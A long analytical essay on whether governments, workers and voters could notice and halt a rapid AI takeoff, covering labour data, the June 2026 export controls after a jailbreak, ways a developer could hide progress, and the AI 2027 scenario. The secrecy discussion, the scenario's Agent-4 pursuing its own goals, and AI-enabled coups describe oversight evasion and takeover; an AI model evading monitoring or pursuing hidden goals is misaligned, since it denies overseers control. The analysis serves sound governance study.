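European studies can compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently on average from similar workers who did not, and the study ruled out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment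 at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

These comparisons are evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. They could miss effects on firms that don't use AI, which might, for instance, stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people later. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots and few were using agents that could carry out long tasks alone.

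AI could reduce incomes without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated income loss is $28 billion a year. Payroll taxes on that sum would be about $4 billion, or roughly 0.25% of federal payroll tax revenue. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the ADP data, which show a change in employment but not in base pay. Edlich and Slok find the largest effects among the lowest earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI.

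The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of an economy in which machines replace labour and growth takes off. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong signs was the share of income going to owners of capital, which matters most for the tax argument. But that share has been rising since long before generative AI.

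The displacement argument needs mass unemployment to come before AI progress accelerates, and so far events have not followed that order. METR judged that the pace of progress at Anthropic had probably doubled since October 2025, while payroll data to June 2026 showed a slow decline confined mostly to young workers. Employment statistics lag behind new technology, and the young workers' gap is still growing. But if the software feedback loop began to accelerate in the next year or so, mass unemployment would probably not yet have given voters a reason to stop it.

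### The containment dilemma

If a takeoff stays mostly inside a few AI developers, it displaces fewer workers and gives voters less reason to object. These developers are likely to displace more workers as they sell more to the rest of the economy.

If a developer used its best models only for its own research, the first people those models could replace would be its own researchers, a few thousand well-paid specialists who can find other work easily. Payroll tax receipts would hardly change. The firm would still have to pay for chips, but it could sell older models or spend investors' money. Anthropic's cash would last about three years at next year's rate of spending, much longer than Forethought's scenario of rapid software progress would take. Job losses would be almost no obstacle to the firm until it released what it had built, and by then the takeoff in capability would have happened.

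Suppose a developer sells its best models as substitutes for office workers, and each displaced worker earned $50,000 and finds no other job. The number of workers displaced for a given amount of revenue depends on the price the developer charges.

| Annual price of the AI, as a share of pay | Workers replaced per $100 billion of sales | Payroll tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | $153 billion |
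| 25% | 8 million | $61 billion |
| 50% | 4 million | $31 billion |
| 80% | 2.5 million | $19 billion |

The United States has roughly 18 million office and administrative workers, so at the lowest price the firm would run out of workers to replace before its sales reached $100 billion. If it charged half of a worker's pay, reaching $100 billion would add 4 million people to the roughly 7 million who were unemployed in mid-2025. Competition would increase the job losses, because developers that undercut each other have to replace more workers to earn the same revenue. A firm like this would probably attract political attention before long.

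But revenue does not always come from replacing workers. Anthropic's sales were running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that came from replacing workers at a quarter of their pay, more than 5 million jobs would have been lost worldwide, and employment data show no sign of losses on that scale. Many customers must be buying help for existing staff, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and a developer can grow a great deal by selling these.

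Once an AI developer outgrows the software market, it will probably have to sell substitutes for labour, and the market for replacing programmers is too small. According to Epoch AI's February essay, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000. A developer that replaced all of these engineers and charged their full pay would earn about $226 billion a year. To earn trillions, it would have to replace far larger groups, including many voters and union members.

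The research firm therefore supports the weak conclusion, because its capability can take off while almost everybody keeps their job. The second firm is a problem for the strong conclusion, because large sales of substitute labour create pressure that could limit them. Employers could soften that pressure by leaving posts empty instead of dismissing people, as they seem to have done with young workers so far.

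AI developers use their new models internally while selling slightly older ones, and the sales help pay for research. This gives voters some indirect influence, since a law that stopped companies replacing office staff with AI would also cut the developers' research budgets. But because the models on sale are older, the public always experiences AI with a delay. If internal models improved as much in six months as they used to in several years, people would be reacting to the effects of systems that were already far out of date.

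### Legitimacy

People who keep their jobs can also object to a takeoff because they do not accept that a few companies should make such large decisions. *Legitimacy* means acceptance of a firm's or government's right to decide, which is different from popularity. Voters who dislike a tax usually pay it because they accept that an elected legislature may set it. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot every day and still deny that its maker has any right to decide how much danger the world should face. A September 2026 panel at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) discussed who decides how much risk is acceptable, as reported in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down*.

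Polls mostly measure fear or experience, and legitimacy only indirectly. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI Just Yet* (2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than 70% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI and about 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to it.

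The YouGov figures can't capture the main pattern in the payroll data, because people rarely know about a job an employer decided not to advertise. But they suggest that the fear comes mostly from what people expect or hear about others. That makes opinion less predictable, because fear could fade if the losses never came, or quickly turn to anger after one large, well-publicised round of layoffs. Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which would increase the anger even if AI's abilities hadn't changed. Amazon, however, attributed its cuts to reducing bureaucracy, Fortune (2026) reported, after eliminating more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 while expanding its work on AI.

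A developer that lost legitimacy could lose customers, permits or staff. For example, a customer whose employees feed an AI system bad data or refuse to use it may conclude that the system does not work and cancel the contract. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports on surveys of this kind of resistance. Such resistance could slow diffusion considerably, but the developer could still use the same model for research.

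Permits are more directly at risk, as the votes on data centres showed. Those votes also suggest that general distrust of AI companies can become part of a local debate about electricity bills or water.

The state routinely protects developers. Courts enforce their contracts and trade secrets, police protect their buildings, and intelligence agencies can warn them about foreign spies. A government is unlikely to withdraw all this protection from a company it considers important to national security, but it could attach conditions. Politicians have more reason to do so when voters do not accept a company's right to decide alone. An elected government can also lend a developer some of its legitimacy by approving what the developer does, but voters who think the industry has captured the government may then distrust both.

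### The 2026 resignations

Staff are best placed to judge whether a developer deserves its freedom. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

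These objections were to how the companies used their power to decide, so they are stronger evidence about legitimacy than about whether a developer will run short of people. Each company employs thousands, and many who share the worry have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Investors still bought heavily into Anthropic's share sale in November.

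Employees also have more power when nearly all of them refuse than when one resigns. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he was back within days. Employees who were equally united could use the same threat to demand a slowdown.

That power may not last. Under the first premise, AI takes over more and more of the research, so a developer has less to fear from losing researchers. Staff therefore have the most influence before the takeoff, when the danger is still uncertain and colleagues are least likely to agree on it. If only the cautious people answer Bengio's appeal and leave, the company keeps most of its capacity and loses those who were most likely to object from inside or warn the public. Their departures would do more to slow a takeoff if they led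 regulators to investigate or persuaded many colleagues to follow.

### From disapproval to action

A sceptic can reply that disapproval usually changes nothing. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Many people called for a boycott, but Facebook's daily users rose from 1.45 billion to 1.52 billion between the first and last quarters of that year. Similarly, Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly after most Americans had told pollsters that they feared job losses. A person who disapproves of AI may still use it because their competitors do, and one customer who stops makes no visible difference.

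People are more likely to act when they control something the company needs at a particular moment. Hollywood's screenwriters had this control in 2023, when their contract expired. They went on strike for 148 days and won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024 and later secured limits on automation. In both cases an existing union could stop work that employers could not quickly move elsewhere. Voters in towns with data centre measures had similar control, because they could vote on a set date on a project that needed approval.

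A shock can also turn long-standing public disapproval into policy. Days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and parliament voted that summer to close the rest. Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement more than 30 years old, a Green party that had served in government, and an important state election less than two weeks away. Countries without these responded much less drastically.

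Workers displaced by AI may lack most of these advantages. A graduate who never gets an interview has no employer to strike against and may not know whether AI was the reason. Young workers in exposed jobs are spread across many industries, and few belong to a union. They can vote, but elections are held on a fixed timetable and cover many other issues. Layoffs of experienced workers at a few well-known employers would be easier to organise around, even if they involved fewer people.

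Even well-organised workers might not be able to slow the takeoff itself. The screenwriters and dockworkers could limit how their own employers used a technology, but they could not stop anybody from developing it. Office workers who won the same protection would slow the growth of AI's economic output. To slow the growth of its capabilities, they would need help from the developers' own staff, the communities that host data centres, or a government willing to restrict research before it had felt the effects.

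## Whether governments would notice and act in time

To stop a takeoff, a government has to notice what a developer is doing, decide to intervene and enforce its decision. If that takes longer than the takeoff itself, the takeoff escapes outside control however strongly people object, and the last part of the fifth premise holds.

Governments have responded to AI at very different speeds. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models about a day after senior officials heard of a flaw in one of them. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

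### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards.

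*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them by 10 p.m.

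Officials learned of the flaw two days after the release, took about a day to decide, and had the models offline within five hours of the letter. But they were already prepared to act. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos in April, warning that it was too dangerous for general release. Measured from that announcement, the response took about two months.

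The government also had earlier chances to object. Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release of Fable, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials changed their position after calls from Amazon and at least five other companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports.

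Acting this fast left little time to check the facts. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also says government researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

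The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of organisations use Mythos again but kept the restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On July 1 Fable returned to the public and Mythos to approved American organisations. During the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

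### The effect on Anthropic's own research

The order affected internal use, but only partly. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country (a *deemed export*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's foreign employees. They were locked out for two weeks, until the letter of June 26 exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

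The restriction did not cover American staff, and foreign employees could still use the company's older models. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the government told Anthropic to stop training new models. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled over a period that included June, though it did not publish a separate figure for those two weeks.

A longer order could have done more damage. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying the same rule to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop leading models, because so many foreigners work on them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This figure overstates how many people an order could exclude, since it includes American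 citizens, and export rules generally don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons either.

The government's power over deemed exports would also weaken as AI took over more of the research, because a deemed export requires a foreign person to receive the technology, and an AI agent has no nationality. A developer whose models did most of the work could keep a small American staff and continue its research. To stop it, the government would need direct power over training or computing.

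Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal even for public models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. An essay from the Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could argue that the models' individual outputs are controlled technology, but objects that the letter targeted the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that a broad reading could cover remote customers and foreign staff who build or maintain AI systems.

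None of this slowed enforcement, because Anthropic obeyed before it argued. Officials could also check that it had complied by trying to use the models. If they ordered a company to stop using an unreleased model in its own data centre, they would need inspectors, access logs or informants to check compliance.

### Voluntary rules and new statutes

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, he had put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted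 partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A second Just Security article argues that the president could not have made the scheme mandatory through this order, because that would require a new statute or an existing authority the order does not invoke. Companies still had reason to cooperate. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI said it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions*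 (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release. A developer may ask officials to assess a model still in development, but the order does not require it to. A company that used a model only for its own research would have no release date. Anthropic's promises at the end of the June dispute have the same limit, since they give officials earlier access to models before "broad release".

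Legislation is much slower. The table compares how long various institutions took to act and how long their decisions took to have an effect.

| Response | Time to decide | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | About 1 day after the call | Under 5 hours |
| Federal voluntary framework | About 2 months after the executive order | Unpublished |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | About 4 months after the Hugging Face attack | No ruling yet |
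| California SB 53 | Nearly 9 months from bill to signature | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | 9 months from bill to signature | 12 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 38 months from proposal to signature | 14 months |

The figure for SB 53 understates how long California took. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill. The European Commission had to wait a further year, until August 2026, before it could fine the makers of general-purpose models.

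How much these delays matter depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't slow the research. The table shows how much more efficient the software would be by the time a government stopped the research.

| Delay before research stops | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
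|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 times | 8 times | 11 times |
| 6 months | 5 times | 64 times | About 600 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | About 4,000 times | Physical limits |
| 22 months | 12 times | About 4 million times | Physical limits |

If r were 0.4, a legislature that took 22 months to act would face software 12 times as efficient as at the start, and progress would be steadily slowing. If r were 1.2, even a six-month response would come after most of the thousandfold gain that Forethought considers fairly plausible. A new statute could therefore arrive in time to govern a slow takeoff, but in a fast one governments would have to rely on powers they already had or pass laws before it began.

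### Secret takeoffs

Even a government that can act within a day may lose most of the available time before it notices anything. A takeoff could stay secret, the argument goes, because outsiders judge progress by the models they can use. A developer could keep releasing modest improvements while using a much better internal model to do its research. The June order began with a test by Amazon, which could not have tested a model that Anthropic kept to itself.

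METR's assessment gives a rough idea of how long it takes to notice an acceleration inside a firm. Even with Anthropic's help, METR finished examining the company's data about a year after the faster period began. An assessor who monitored continuously would notice sooner, but a regulator without access might take longer. A year is too long if software efficiency can rise a thousandfold in six months.

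Outsiders do have other ways of noticing, though each has gaps.

Satellites can track new data centres, and utilities know how much electricity each one draws, so a takeoff that needed many new chips would be hard to hide. A software takeoff on existing chips would be much easier to hide, because a developer that moved chips from serving customers to research inside the same buildings might barely change its power use.

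A company that suddenly stopped advertising for researchers while its spending grew would attract attention. A halt in publishing can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. But AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so a little more secrecy would be hard to detect.

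People inside a company can warn the public, as Coxon did when leaving Anthropic. The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of speaking out in a given month, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18% a month, or about 70% over six months. A developer could therefore keep a secret longer by telling fewer employees, which becomes easier as AI does more of their work.

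Outside evaluators can correct a company's own account if the company gives them access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Officials who were waiting for full automation could have missed that earlier acceleration.

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is strong evidence against complete secrecy, since the company had a legal reason to reveal what a rival or a regulator might want to know. But a filing can be months out of date, and companies with no public investors do not have to make one.

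Anthropic's conduct with Mythos is also evidence against the secrecy argument. The company announced the model in April, before it was ready to release it widely, and offered it first to 12 partners and then to about 40 more American software companies. It wanted them to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. But a developer whose model was good mainly at AI research would have less reason to tell anyone.

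A large AI developer seems unlikely to keep its progress completely secret, but officials could easily know that it was progressing quickly without knowing how quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly addressed this by using the Defense Production Act to make developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. But the rule would have revealed large training runs more reliably than a long series of small algorithmic improvements, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

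### The government in *AI 2027*

A government that notices a takeoff early may still be slow to respond. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three colleagues in April 2025, follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, through 2027. In the scenario, the government learns of the takeoff near its start and still struggles to control it.

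| Month | Progress inside OpenBrain | What the US government knows and does |
|---|---|---|
| February | An AI called Agent-2 is making algorithmic progress about three times as fast | OpenBrain briefs officials. After China steals the model, the government helps guard the company |
| March to May | Agent-3 codes better than any human | The president's advisers see an early version and expect human-level AI soon, but change little |
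| August | AI does most of the research | The White House recognises an intelligence explosion and prepares for a contest with China |
| September and October | Agent-4 raises the pace about 50-fold, and staff find signs that it is pursuing its own goals | A leak reaches the press. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee |

The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the members vote 6–4 to continue, and later AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, they vote 6–4 to slow down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, and OpenBrain's researchers build a safer AI.

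OpenBrain tells the government about Agent-2 because the executive branch is the only body that could stop it and would probably find out anyway. But the government is slow to decide what to do. Eight months pass between the February briefing and the creation of a committee with real authority over the project, while the pace of research rises from about three times its old level to about 50 times.

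This result depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that software progress can accelerate this much on limited compute. In the scenario, a shortage of compute for experiments holds hundreds of thousands of fast AI researchers to the 50-fold gain, but sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett would expect the shortage to limit progress much earlier. The second is that China stays close behind. By October the leading Chinese developer is only about two months behind, partly because of the theft, so officials think that even a short pause could lose them the lead. If China were two years behind, officials would have much less reason to accept the danger. The third is that the evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive, since clear proof that it was plotting against its makers would presumably have changed a few votes.

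The June 2026 case makes the scenario's government look slow. The real government ordered Fable, a commercial product, withdrawn over a flaw that Anthropic, its maker, considered minor, despite warnings that this would help China. But the withdrawal cost Anthropic sales and left its research mostly intact, whereas officials in the scenario would have had to give up the research itself to stop Agent-4. The real government also lifted its order within three weeks.

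In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. They brought their dates forward again in 2026. Later dates would give governments longer to pass laws and arrange access before a takeoff began. But later dates alone would not lengthen the eight months between the briefing and the committee, because that interval depends on how fast AI research accelerates once the takeoff starts.

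### Whether developers could outgrow oversight

A government that acts late may also have less power to act. If a few people controlled the only AI systems that could do most skilled work, they could use them to lobby, litigate, influence voters or break into computer networks on a scale no opponent could match. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes an even more serious danger. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that were loyal to one leader and could replace those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The leader could be the head of a company or a government.

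A takeoff contained within a few firms makes it harder for governments to notice and act in time, because only those firms have the strongest systems. If rivals, regulators and courts all had models of similar quality, they could use those models to check each other. When only one company has such models, officials may have to rely on that company's AI to find out what the company is doing.

Governments are already becoming dependent on AI companies' models, and a government that needs a model to protect its banks will hesitate to switch it off. Trump's June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain advanced AI to defend themselves. The Commerce Department first lifted its controls on Mythos for organisations that defend computer networks.

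The main reply is that developers depend on the state even more. Their chips sit in buildings at known addresses and run on electricity that a utility can cut off. They also rely on courts and security services to protect their contracts and models. Anthropic's response in June supports this. The company disagreed with the order, could have called on lawyers who doubted its legality, and had just raised $65 billion privately. It still obeyed within hours because refusing could have brought criminal penalties.

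Anthropic also relied on the courts to protect it from the administration, so it was in no position to ignore their rulings. In an earlier dispute over military uses of its models, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The English East India Company shows how long a powerful firm can remain dependent in this way. Around 1800 it had its own army of about 200,000 men, larger than Britain's. But its right to trade came from a charter that Parliament had to renew every 20 years, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end its trading monopolies. The Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. AI developers need no special law to operate, so they have no expiring charter that would give officials a regular occasion to renegotiate. Officials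 have to choose when to act and take the blame for the disruption.

Developers' dependence on the state protects the public only while officials are willing to use the leverage it gives them and AI cannot yet replace the people who enforce their orders. It offers no protection if officials and developers work together. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the government intervenes in time, and a committee of about ten people ends up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.
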